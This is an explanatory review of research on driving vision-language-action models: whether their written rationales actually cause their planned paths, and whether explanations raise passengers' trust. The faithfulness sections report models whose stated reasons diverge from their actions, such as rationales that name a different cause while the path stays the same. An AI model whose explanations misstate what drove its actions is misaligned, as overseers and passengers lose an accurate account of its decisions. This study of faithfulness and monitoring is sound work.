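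Integrated Gradients, the method that *TuringPAI* applied to a seven-camera driving model, gave mixed results when a network's layers were scrambled. Scrambling just the top layers destroyed the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the output, but people could still make out the bird from the original picture in the map. This is because the method multiplies its gradients by the picture, so the picture's shapes show through. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this step, the maps did respond to scrambling. A recognisable cyclist in an Integrated Gradients map is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the cyclist.

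Later work has also questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these too. The original verdict on that method may therefore partly reflect the choice of task, but a map that does not depend on the network still cannot help anyone debug it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to object detectors, which are closer than image classifiers to a car's perception software.

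Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. Kim and Canny's method blanks out each highlighted area to check whether it affected the steering.

### Comparing models trained with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the path planned by driving vision-language-action models depends on their written reasoning. They trained versions of the same models with different information left out, using about 50,000 samples of real driving. The planning scores barely changed without the written reasoning, but fell sharply without the text inputs describing the car's own motion and route. A version given only those text inputs, with no camera images or reasoning, matched or beat the full version.

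Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the models they compared had learned different things. A model trained without rationales may learn another way to plan equally well, even if a model trained with them uses them. To find out whether a particular model uses its reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning text without changing the model, and see whether the plan changes.

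### Five contradictory rationales for one scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light and replaced each model's rationale with five others in turn. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, and another stated that the light had turned red and the car must brake immediately. The other three called for accelerating through, turning left and turning right. If the planned path depended on the rationale, the five paths should have diverged.

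The researchers tested two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models. With the camera images and the car's recent motion available, the five paths were nearly identical for all four models. OpenREAD's paths spread out somewhat when the researchers hid the images, and clearly when they hid the motion history as well. Alpamayo-1.5's paths did not spread out in either case. The general-purpose models produced degenerate paths without the images. The researchers also removed the rationale but kept the other inputs, and Alpamayo-1.5 planned practically the same path.

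This evidence is striking but thin. It comes from a single scene, the researchers judged the spread from plots, and they call the result an "existence proof". The false rationales also contradicted the pictures, which still showed a green light. A model that ignores a false report of a red light is arguably driving well, and it might still use its text where the pictures are ambiguous.

The main benchmark is much larger, with 13 models, 7,285 questions about what matters in a scene and why, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. Models' accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to their path error, with a correlation of about −0.1. When a prompt described a change to the scene, ORION kept essentially its original path in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive in 89.0%. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path meaningfully and in the right direction 48.7% of the time. These changes, too,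 were described only in words, while the images showed the original scene.

### Editing the rationale and removing the object it names

The most thorough test so far is *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026). It covers four driving models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5) on 799 scenes from one dataset, DriveLM, and 349 from another, PhysicalAI-AV. One of its edits works like this:

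1. The model writes a rationale, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side," and plans a path.
2. A separate language model reverses the decision: "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side."
3. The researchers feed the reversed sentence back in place of the original, with the same images, motion history and random seed, and the driving model plans a new path.
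4. They measure the average distance between matching points on the two paths.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning.
6. They subtract the paraphrase's effect from the reversal's effect.

In symbols, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path from the model's own rationale, $a_{\text{edit}}$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ are the paths from the edited and paraphrased versions, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. The subtraction is needed because a path may shift with any change of wording. If a reversal moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 (invented figures), only 0.6 metres would count as a response to the meaning.

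The reversal moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the reversal had 19% of that effect. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Another scene's decision | Decision reversed | Decision negated by template |
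|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This is unsurprising for ORION, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model, not the text itself. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's rationale, by contrast, moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, so the model apparently does not need the text to plan its usual path. However, a wrong rationale moved the path noticeably.

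Chembu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo-1.5 did not need its rationale, but they saw no response to false rationales. The larger study deserves more weight, though the two results may be compatible. A shift of about half a metre could be hard to see on a plot of a whole path, and an average over 349 scenes can include many scenes with no response at all. Manalu and colleagues also used scenes in the format for which NVIDIA built the model, while Chembu and colleagues did not.

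The percentages need some care because blanking the cameras measures how far a path can move, not how far it must move to follow the text. Steering right around a truck instead of left might shift a path by only a metre or two, so even a model that followed the text perfectly could score well below 100%.

Manalu and colleagues then erased objects that a model's rationale had named as the reason for a manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with their shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. When they ran the models again, the new rationales never mentioned the missing object as present or relevant, but the planned paths did not always change with the rationales. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would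 nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned roughly the same path as before. The researchers found such cases by inspection and do not report how often they occurred.

They also checked whether unedited rationales matched the paths that came with them. When AutoVLA's text stated left or right on DriveLM, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The same was true in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. Some of this gap may come from the measure. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests real turns, while the Alpamayo text often describes small nudges within a lane. A car that nudges left and then follows a right-hand bend ends up on the right, which counts as a mismatch. Even so, a reader could learn almost nothing from the Alpamayo text about which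 side the path ends on. Such mismatches can at least be detected, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that look for them during driving.

AutoVLA's text usually gives the same direction as its planned path, but changing the text hardly changes the path. This agreement is therefore poor evidence that the text produced the path.

### Hiding the cause of an accident

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested five small vision-language models (one to seven billion parameters) on videos of accidents. The models chose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed, but did not plan paths. Some versions had learned to write a counterfactual first, along the lines of "if the underlying cause had not been present, the accident would not have occurred".

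The researchers hid the object that caused the accident, then an irrelevant object, then a patch of background, and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to write counterfactuals, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52% when background was hidden. Since hiding background changed the decision so often, the model was probably reacting to the mask as much as to what it covered, a problem that Manalu and colleagues reduced with their realistic erasures. Still, the similar rates across the three conditions suggest that the model had not identified the cause.

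Learning to write counterfactuals did change the models' behaviour. On ordinary videos with no accident, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time if it had learned to write them, and 25% if it had not. The heat maps of both versions overlapped about equally poorly with the objects that caused the accidents. The training seems to have made the model more cautious but no better at identifying hazards.

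### What it means when the path does not change

A model's explanation can give the real reason for the car's path even if editing the explanation leaves the path unchanged. Suppose a model detects a pedestrian and uses the detection separately to write its explanation and to plan the path. The car slows because of the pedestrian, so the explanation "Slowing for the pedestrian" is correct. If a researcher changes the explanation to "The road is clear," the car will still slow, because the path never depended on the text.

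An explanation is faithful if it names the right cause of the path, even if it was written after the event. Removing the pedestrian tests this, whereas editing the text tests whether the text helped to cause the path. The object-removal results therefore matter more to engineers and investigators, although most of the published numbers are for edited text.

Text that doesn't reflect how the model made its decision may still describe the scene correctly. In the study by Manalu and colleagues, the rationales no longer mentioned any object that had been erased from the pictures, so they were responding to the pictures. That might be enough for a passenger. An engineer could use such text to check what the model had detected, but not how it had used the detection, which was where Motional's test car went wrong with cyclists. Such a rationale could have mentioned the cyclist every time and led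 the engineers to think the car was working properly.

In some models the text clearly does affect the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, reports a test of a model that writes its reasoning before its decision. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with incorrect reasoning, the model's F1 score for navigation decisions (a measure that combines missed and mistaken choices) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. An engineer reading that model's text is therefore reading part of what produced the decision, but errors in the text can also cause driving errors.

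Lin and colleagues then had the model decide first and explain afterwards. Across driving and robot-handling tasks, this worked better than both reasoning first and conventional training without reasoning. The benefit of reasoning first shrank or disappeared as the underlying models became more capable. Developers of strong models therefore have a performance reason to put the explanation after the decision, where it cannot have influenced the decision. Such explanations might still name the right causes, but only tests like object removal could show that they do.

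### Whether training can tighten the link

Defenders of written rationales can reply that most of these models learned to imitate good text and good driving, and that nobody rewarded them enough for making the two fit together. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, put this to the test. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and then plans a path. They trained a second model, a critic called Pinocchio, to judge five links:

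- whether the description fits the camera image;
- whether the justification follows from the description;
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification;
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre;
- whether the path fits the justification.

A rationale counts as consistent only if all five links hold. The critic learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100 rationales, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87% on examples not used in training.

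The researchers then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, rewarding it for accurate paths and for consistency, as judged by the critic. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, they compared it with versions trained on other rewards. Path error here is the average distance from a human driver's path.

| Reward used in training | Consistent rationales | Path error |
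|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Tests with swapped-in reasoning | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, as judged by a general model | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and the critic's score | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Training with the critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy alone, but also increased path error slightly, by about 4%. Almost four in ten rationales still had at least one broken link, and in 29% of cases the path did not fit the justification. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and graded the final results. That advantage could matter, because the critic led the general judge by only four points.

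In a harder test, the researchers edited hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way into 66 German scenes. The critic-trained model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes that is about five successes against three.

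The researchers acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that all five links can hold even when another part of the network produces the path. Consistency is therefore necessary for the kind of faithfulness they want, but does not prove it. AutoVLA suggests that this is a practical worry, because its text and path matched in direction, yet editing the text made little difference to the path. The critic-trained model would have to be tested with the same text edits and object removals before its rationales could be called more faithful, not just more consistent.

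Comparing the two Alpamayo models provides a rough version of that test. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 went through reinforcement learning; the released version of Alpamayo-R1 that they tested had not. Inserting another scene's decision shifted the path 2% as much as blanking the cameras did in Alpamayo-R1, and 14% as much in Alpamayo-1.5. For negated decisions, the figure rose from 3% to 18%. This is the best evidence that training can give the text more influence over the path. However, the share of paths that ended on the stated side did not improve (49% in Alpamayo-R1 and 46% in Alpamayo-1.5).

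Rewarding consistency may also weaken a model's reasoning. On the questions in *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues paired it with. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, lost only 2.3 points. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward discouraged any reasoning that did not fit typical driving, but they base this on three models and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. Part of the loss may also be a failure to follow instructions, since Alpamayo-1.5 scored below chance and the benchmark marks answers in the wrong format as wrong.

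Another approach is to improve the examples a model learns from. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training text from a rule-based planner's record of the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to each path. These are the true reasons for the example paths, unlike the reasons that human annotators wrote for BDD-X. A network trained on them could still learn to explain and to drive as two separate skills. CW-Net's design avoids that risk, but it limits explanations to a short list of concepts instead of free text.

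## Whether explanations raise trust

Explanations raise trust in only some experiments, even though trust should be the easiest benefit to achieve, since even an empty explanation can reassure people. They raise trust most when the car gives them before it acts, and they improve people's understanding of the car more reliably than their trust in it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated or filmed rides in sessions of about an hour or less.

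### Telling drivers why the car is braking

Researchers who write that explanations raise trust often cite *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). In its experiment, 64 Stanford University students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard no message.

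After the drive, the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Koo and colleagues combined these ratings into a score for machine acceptance, which averaged 24.32 in the two groups that heard a reason and 21.35 in the two that did not, a statistically significant difference. These scores must be totals out of 40, although the paper calls them averages of ten-point ratings. The lower figure combines the silent group with the group that heard only "Car is braking", so the difference between the scores does not measure how much better a reason is than silence.

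Acceptance is not quite the same as trust, but the caption of the paper's acceptance graph describes a higher score as greater trust, and later papers cite the experiment as evidence about trust. There is some justification for this, because Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had people rate a simulated car on a similar list of adjectives and found a correlation of 0.78 between those ratings and trust in the car. The acceptance result is therefore reasonable but only suggestive evidence about trust.

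Koo and colleagues also compared six measures of driving and found a significant effect on only one, how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. The researchers suggest that hearing only about the car's action made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive. The statistic in the paper, F(1, 60) = 6.92, gives a p-value of about 0.011 (the probability of a result at least this strong if the messages made no difference), not below 0.01 as reported. With six measures, the result would fail a strict correction for multiple tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

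The results on students' feelings are harder to interpret. Koo and colleagues combined ratings of "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", and state that they reversed the scale so that higher scores mean more positive feelings. The average was 15.57 for students who heard both the action and the reason, and 11.75 for those who did not hear about the action. On the stated scale, hearing both made students feel better, but the researchers conclude that it made them feel worse. Either they described the scale wrongly or their conclusion is backwards. They also report a p-value below 0.001 for F(1, 60) = 5.90, but the correct value is about 0.018. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the conclusion that the safest message also caused more negative feelings, but the numbers Koo and colleagues published do not clearly support it.

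What drivers like may still conflict with what helps them. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study of 39 drivers. They preferred more information, although it may have slowed their response to road hazards.

### Speaking before or after the car acts

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations. Their 32 participants, whose average age was 27, sat in a stationary Nissan surrounded by screens and took four simulated rides of six to eight minutes. The car drove at Level 4 automation, so they never had to take over. On one ride, the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and on another it did so within a second afterwards. On a third ride, it explained its planned action and asked for permission. The remaining ride had no explanations.

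After each ride, participants rated the car's competence, predictability, dependability and other qualities on a standard trust questionnaire. They trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it was silent (p = 0.013), explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). Explanations afterwards did not raise trust above that for the silent ride. The average of the "before" and "after" ratings did not differ significantly from the ratings for silence (p = 0.482). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the rides.

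Du and colleagues conclude that a car has to give its explanation before it acts. However, each ride had its own set of events, so the rides differed in more than the explanations.

| Ride | Events on the road | Example of an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Detour around roadworks; swerving vehicle ahead; police car on the shoulder | None |
| Explanation before | Oversized vehicle ahead; detour around heavy traffic; police car approaching from behind | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
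| Explanation after | Police car on the shoulder; truck stopping abruptly; detour around a hazard | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Police car approaching from behind; unclear lane markings; vehicle with hazard lights on | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

The researchers tried to make the rides comparable by including a police car, a detour and another vehicle in each. However, a swerving vehicle or an abruptly stopped truck may unsettle passengers more than an oversized vehicle that only slows them down. Trust may have been higher in the "before" ride partly because that ride was calmer. The researchers varied the order of the rides, but this cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the events, and their discussion of limitations does not mention the problem. The similar anxiety ratings suggest that no ride was much more frightening than the others,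 but trust could still depend on how well the car seemed to handle each event.

Participants also knew what was being compared, because a briefing told them that the rides would differ in how the car presented information. They may therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. At the end, they ranked the four ways of presenting information by how much they had trusted the car. Asking for permission ranked about as high as explaining beforehand, although it had scored lower on the questionnaire.

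Du and colleagues argue that timing also explains why earlier results differed. In an experiment by Forster and colleagues (2017), people trusted a car more when it said aloud what it was about to do. In a study by Körber and colleagues (2018), the car explained its requests for the driver to take over only after making them, and trust did not rise significantly.

The two experiments also differ in ways that could matter as much as timing. Forster and colleagues added a voice as well as an explanation, and people rated the talking car as more human-like, so the voice alone may have raised trust. Körber and colleagues explained why the car had stopped driving. A car usually issues a takeover request because it cannot handle something, and learning what that was gives the driver no obvious reason to trust the car more, whenever the explanation comes.

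Other comparisons of timing also favour early explanations, but they are not very independent. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, review the experiments on self-driving cars for lessons on designing autonomous ships. They found five studies that compared timings. Four of these included explanations after the event, and none of the four found that timing best. At least three of the five studies come from Du's group at the University of Michigan, and one of those had only eight participants. In a later study by the group, with 118 participants, the effect of explanations on trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

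### Better understanding without more trust

Körber and colleagues had 40 participants, normally too few to show that an effect is absent, but they reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Ranjan and colleagues list the factors for trust as 0.32 and 0.31, meaning that the data were about three times as likely if explanations made no difference to trust as if they did. This is modest evidence for no effect, which is more informative than a result that fails to reach significance. For participants' understanding of the system, the Bayes factor was 14.71 in favour of an improvement.

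*Why Not Explain?*, a 2021 study by Omeiza's group, had 101 people assess driving events with different types of explanation, such as answers to "why" and "why not" questions. Causal explanations improved participants' understanding and task performance, but did not directly improve their trust in the car. Ranjan and colleagues list a p-value of 0.71 for trust in this study, which is far from significant.

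In the review by Ranjan and colleagues, understanding improved in all six studies that measured it. Five of the six used questions written by their own researchers instead of an established questionnaire, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A passenger can understand why a car acts as it does and still not trust it. For example, a passenger who is told that the car is braking for a plastic bag also learns that it brakes for harmless objects. Whether trust should rise depends on how well the car drives, which most of these experiments did not vary.

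### Inferring trust from a choice of seat

Shen and colleagues drew a conclusion about trust from a study in which no one rode with explanations, even in a simulator. They showed 18 people 38 short driving clips without explanations. After each clip, participants rated how necessary an explanation would be and ranked possible wordings. At the end, they chose where they would sit in an ordinary car, in a self-driving car without explanations, and in a self-driving car with them.

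Some participants chose a different seat once the imagined self-driving car could explain itself. Shen and colleagues report that 83.3% of them moved because they felt more relaxed, and conclude that explanations raise trust. That percentage could be as few as five people out of six. The researchers counted a move to the back seat as relaxation if the person wanted comfort, but as anxiety if the person thought the back was safer. They did not test whether the changes were statistically significant. At most, the answers show that some people expect to feel better in a car that explains itself.

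The ratings from the same study are more useful for deciding when a car should explain its actions. On a ten-point scale, the average need for an explanation ranged from 2.27 for one clip to 8.22 for another. People also disagreed about the same clip, with a typical standard deviation of almost three points. They agreed most about emergencies, such as sudden braking, and least about ordinary driving. A car that explains every action to every passenger will therefore give many of them explanations they do not want.

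### Pictures, tone of voice and silence

Visual explanations seem to raise trust in small experiments, but it is less clear whether their content matters. Colley (2021) compared four kinds of visual display with no display in a virtual-reality study of 20 people. All four increased trust and perceived safety, with little difference between them. Perhaps any sign that the car detects its surroundings reassures passengers, or perhaps 20 people were too few to reveal the differences. But *AR4CAD*, a simulator study of 18 people, found that trust depended strongly on showing the car's driving decisions and other road users, and less on showing information about the location.

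The tone of an explanation can also affect people's feelings without adding information about the car. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people aged 18 to 70 watched 15- to 25-second videos online. Each person saw the same type of event three times, once with a bare status message, once with a neutral reason, and once with the same reason plus soothing words.

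Both kinds of explanation raised trust and lowered perceived risk compared with the status message. The soothing version also produced the most positive feelings, although it contained no more information than the neutral one. But the differences were small. Message style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust ratings. People were no more satisfied with the explanations than with the status message, and no more willing to use a self-driving car.

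Jin and colleagues analysed each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people. This mistake probably makes the test comparing styles too strict, because it treats stable differences between people as noise. But it makes comparisons between types of event too lenient, since each person saw only one type. The finding that people were more satisfied with explanations of emergency braking than of following another vehicle is therefore less certain than it appears.

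Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, asked whether the car needs to announce every event. Their 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, rode in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car in virtual reality. They watched the road, counted things on a phone with breaks for advertisements, or watched a video on the phone. In one part of the experiment, the car announced all six events as they happened. In the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and did not mention a crossing pedestrian, a work zone or a slight slowdown.

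Trust was almost identical, at 4.95 out of 7 when the car always spoke and 4.96 when it spoke selectively. Participants found the selective car much less disruptive (2.14 compared with 3.71) but also less useful (3.71 compared with 4.51). They were rating their trust in the car's decision to speak or stay silent, which is narrower than trust in its driving. On a broader set of questions after each part, they reported slightly more trust in the selective car, but the difference was not significant.

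Although average trust was equal, it differed somewhat between events. Participants tended to trust the selective car more when it did not announce a slight slowdown (4.98 compared with 4.29), but less when it did not announce a pedestrian (4.63 compared with 5.29). Neither difference was significant on its own, but the effect of selective speech varied significantly with the importance of the event. One participant wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." An announcement can therefore be worth making even when passengers can already see why the car is acting as it is.

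Preferences also depended on how much people already trusted self-driving cars. Those with more initial trust gave the selective car relatively higher trust ratings (a correlation of 0.72), while those with less tended to prefer the talkative one. A company that tests its announcements on enthusiasts could therefore choose a car that makes too few announcements for the people it most needs to persuade. Hamid and colleagues did not include a car that never spoke, so their experiment cannot show whether explanations raised trust.

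### Riders on real roads

Real traffic offers a better test because passengers face some actual risk. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took people on the road in real vehicles and used mixed reality to add visual explanations to their view. Although the display gave no causes, showing what the vehicle had perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding to mental effort.

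This need not contradict Koo and colleagues' finding that reasons worked better than descriptions of actions. A driver given the message "Car is braking" learns something that the braking will make obvious a second later. When a display marks a pedestrian, passengers learn that the car has detected the pedestrian, which they could not otherwise know, and they can usually work out the reason for braking from that.

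However, the team simulated the vehicle's perception and attention instead of using a self-driving system, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where one of the researchers works. The result shows how people respond to a good display, but a real car's display would also include the car's errors.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, used a shuttle that really drove itself. In one of their field studies, 36 people in Germany rode for about eight minutes through real traffic in a 30 km/h zone, with the safety operator that German law requires. Half of them saw a display of driving data. Those riders found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control than the others, but the two groups' ratings of trust, perceived safety and transparency did not differ significantly.

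This study comes closest to the test that matters, but it cannot settle the question. With 18 people in each group, it would reliably detect only a very large effect, of nearly one standard deviation. The paper does not state that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display improved riders' understanding of the shuttle's actions, but the transparency scores do not clearly support this.

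### Counting the results

Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 papers published between January 2015 and January 2023, and 14 of them measured the effect of explanations on trust. By their count, trust rose significantly in seven of these, although in two the effect depended on timing or perceived risk. Trust rose, but not significantly, in six and did not change in one.

Three of the 14 studies do not belong in this count. The study by Shen and colleagues is among the seven successes, but the significance test the review lists for it was about the wording of explanations, not trust. Another of the seven, by Lundberg and colleagues, concerned a system for detecting intrusions into a vehicle, and its participants experienced no driving. One of the studies without a significant result measured the trust of pedestrians, who saw a display on the outside of the vehicle. Without these three, trust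 rose significantly in five of 11 studies.

Five out of 11 is still far more than chance would produce. If explanations had no effect, only about one study in 40 should find a significant rise. Some of the other six studies may have missed a real effect because they were small. But researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing, and the review included only published work. The largest of the 14 studies, with 340 participants, only just reached significance (p = 0.040). Explanations probably raise trust in some conditions, but the average effect is unlikely to be large.

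The review is less reliable on anxiety. Its text reports that anxiety fell significantly in four of five studies, but its table shows a significant fall in only one.

A larger review from Queensland University of Technology, *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, selected 59 of 266 articles published between 2000 and April 2024. It concludes that explanations should come before an action and give the reasoning behind it, not just describe it, although the best timing needs more research. It recommends combining speech and pictures only if they convey different information, and using pictures alone otherwise, and it calls for real-world tests. The advice to give reasons fits the results of Koo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, but the on-road study by Kim and colleagues suggests that showing what the car has detected can sometimes be enough.

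The table compares the main experiments. Only some of them measured trust in the vehicle itself.

| Study | People | Automation | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 | Driver in control, with automatic braking | Reason or no reason | Machine acceptance | Higher with a reason |
| Körber and colleagues | 40 | Car that requests takeovers | Explanation after the request or none | Trust questionnaire | Modest evidence of no effect |
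| Du and colleagues | 32 | Level 4 | Explanation before, after, with a request for permission, or none | Trust questionnaire | Higher only with explanations before |
| *Why Not Explain?* | 101 | Self-driving car | Different types of explanation | Perceived trust | No significant increase |
| Shen and colleagues | 18 | Imagined self-driving car | With or without explanations | Choice of seat | Some people seemed more relaxed; no significance test |
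| Jin and colleagues | 270 | Filmed self-driving car | Neutral reason, soothing reason or status message | Trust questionnaire | Slightly higher with either reason |
| Hamid and colleagues | 41 | Level 4 | Speaking every time or selectively | Trust in the decision to speak | No difference |
| Schneider and colleagues | 36 | Level 4, with a safety operator | Driving display or none | Trust questionnaire | No significant difference |

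### Young participants and short rides

Many participants were young, and some were unusually well disposed to the technology. The studies that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed had a median sample of 40 people, and six recruited from technical institutes, where people tended to trust self-driving cars before the experiment began. An explanation can't raise a trust rating much if it is already six out of seven. Du and colleagues also told their participants that the car could drive safely on its own and handle all situations as well as an average human driver, and the average trust rating across their four rides was 5.64 out of 7. Explanations might raise trust more among nervous passengers, or they might make them more nervous by drawing attention to hazards.

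Most of these experiments also tested explanations in a single session, so they can't show whether the benefit grows or fades with repeated use. A passenger may want to know on a first ride that the car has noticed a cyclist, but may be tired of such announcements by the twentieth.

A convincing test would randomly assign robotaxi passengers to rides with or without explanations and follow them over several weeks. It would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect on trust (0.3 standard deviations). Almost none of these experiments recruited that many, but it is a small number for a commercial robotaxi service. Hamid and colleagues mention a US service that had covered 7.14 million miles with no driver on board.

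## What happens when explanations are wrong or reveal mistakes

In most of the experiments on trust, the car's explanations matched the scene. On a real road, a car will sometimes announce that it is braking for a cyclist when its passengers can see a pedestrian. The car may have identified the pedestrian correctly, and the software that generates its explanations produced the wrong word. Or the perception software may have mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, in which case the explanation accurately reveals an error that did not affect the braking.

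*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that an AI system's prediction can be right while its explanation is wrong, and the reverse. Passengers hear the same faulty explanation whether the mistake came from the car's perception or from the explanation software. A perception mistake might matter at the next crossing, whereas an error in the explanation software tells them little about the driving.

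### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people react when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They made simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds, showing events such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each of 232 people in the United States watched three versions of nine randomly assigned scenes. The versions differed only in the explanation, which the car spoke and displayed on its dashboard.

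| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |

The researchers analysed 24 of their 27 scenes and excluded the other three because they found faults in the driving itself, such as speeding. After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on a self-driving car in that situation or take control themselves.

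| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to account for scenes that make everyone uneasy and people who give low ratings to everything. The model treats each rating as a typical score for that level of accuracy, plus an adjustment for the scene and another for the person. A wrong reason lowered comfort by an estimated 1.08 points and confidence in the driving by 1.46. Getting both the action and the reason wrong lowered them by 1.85 and 2.29. These estimates are close to the differences between the plain averages because each person saw all three versions of a scene. The model assumes that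 errors bother everyone equally, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are, but effects this large would almost certainly still appear in a stricter analysis.

The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. A likely reason is that people don't judge a car's abilities separately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

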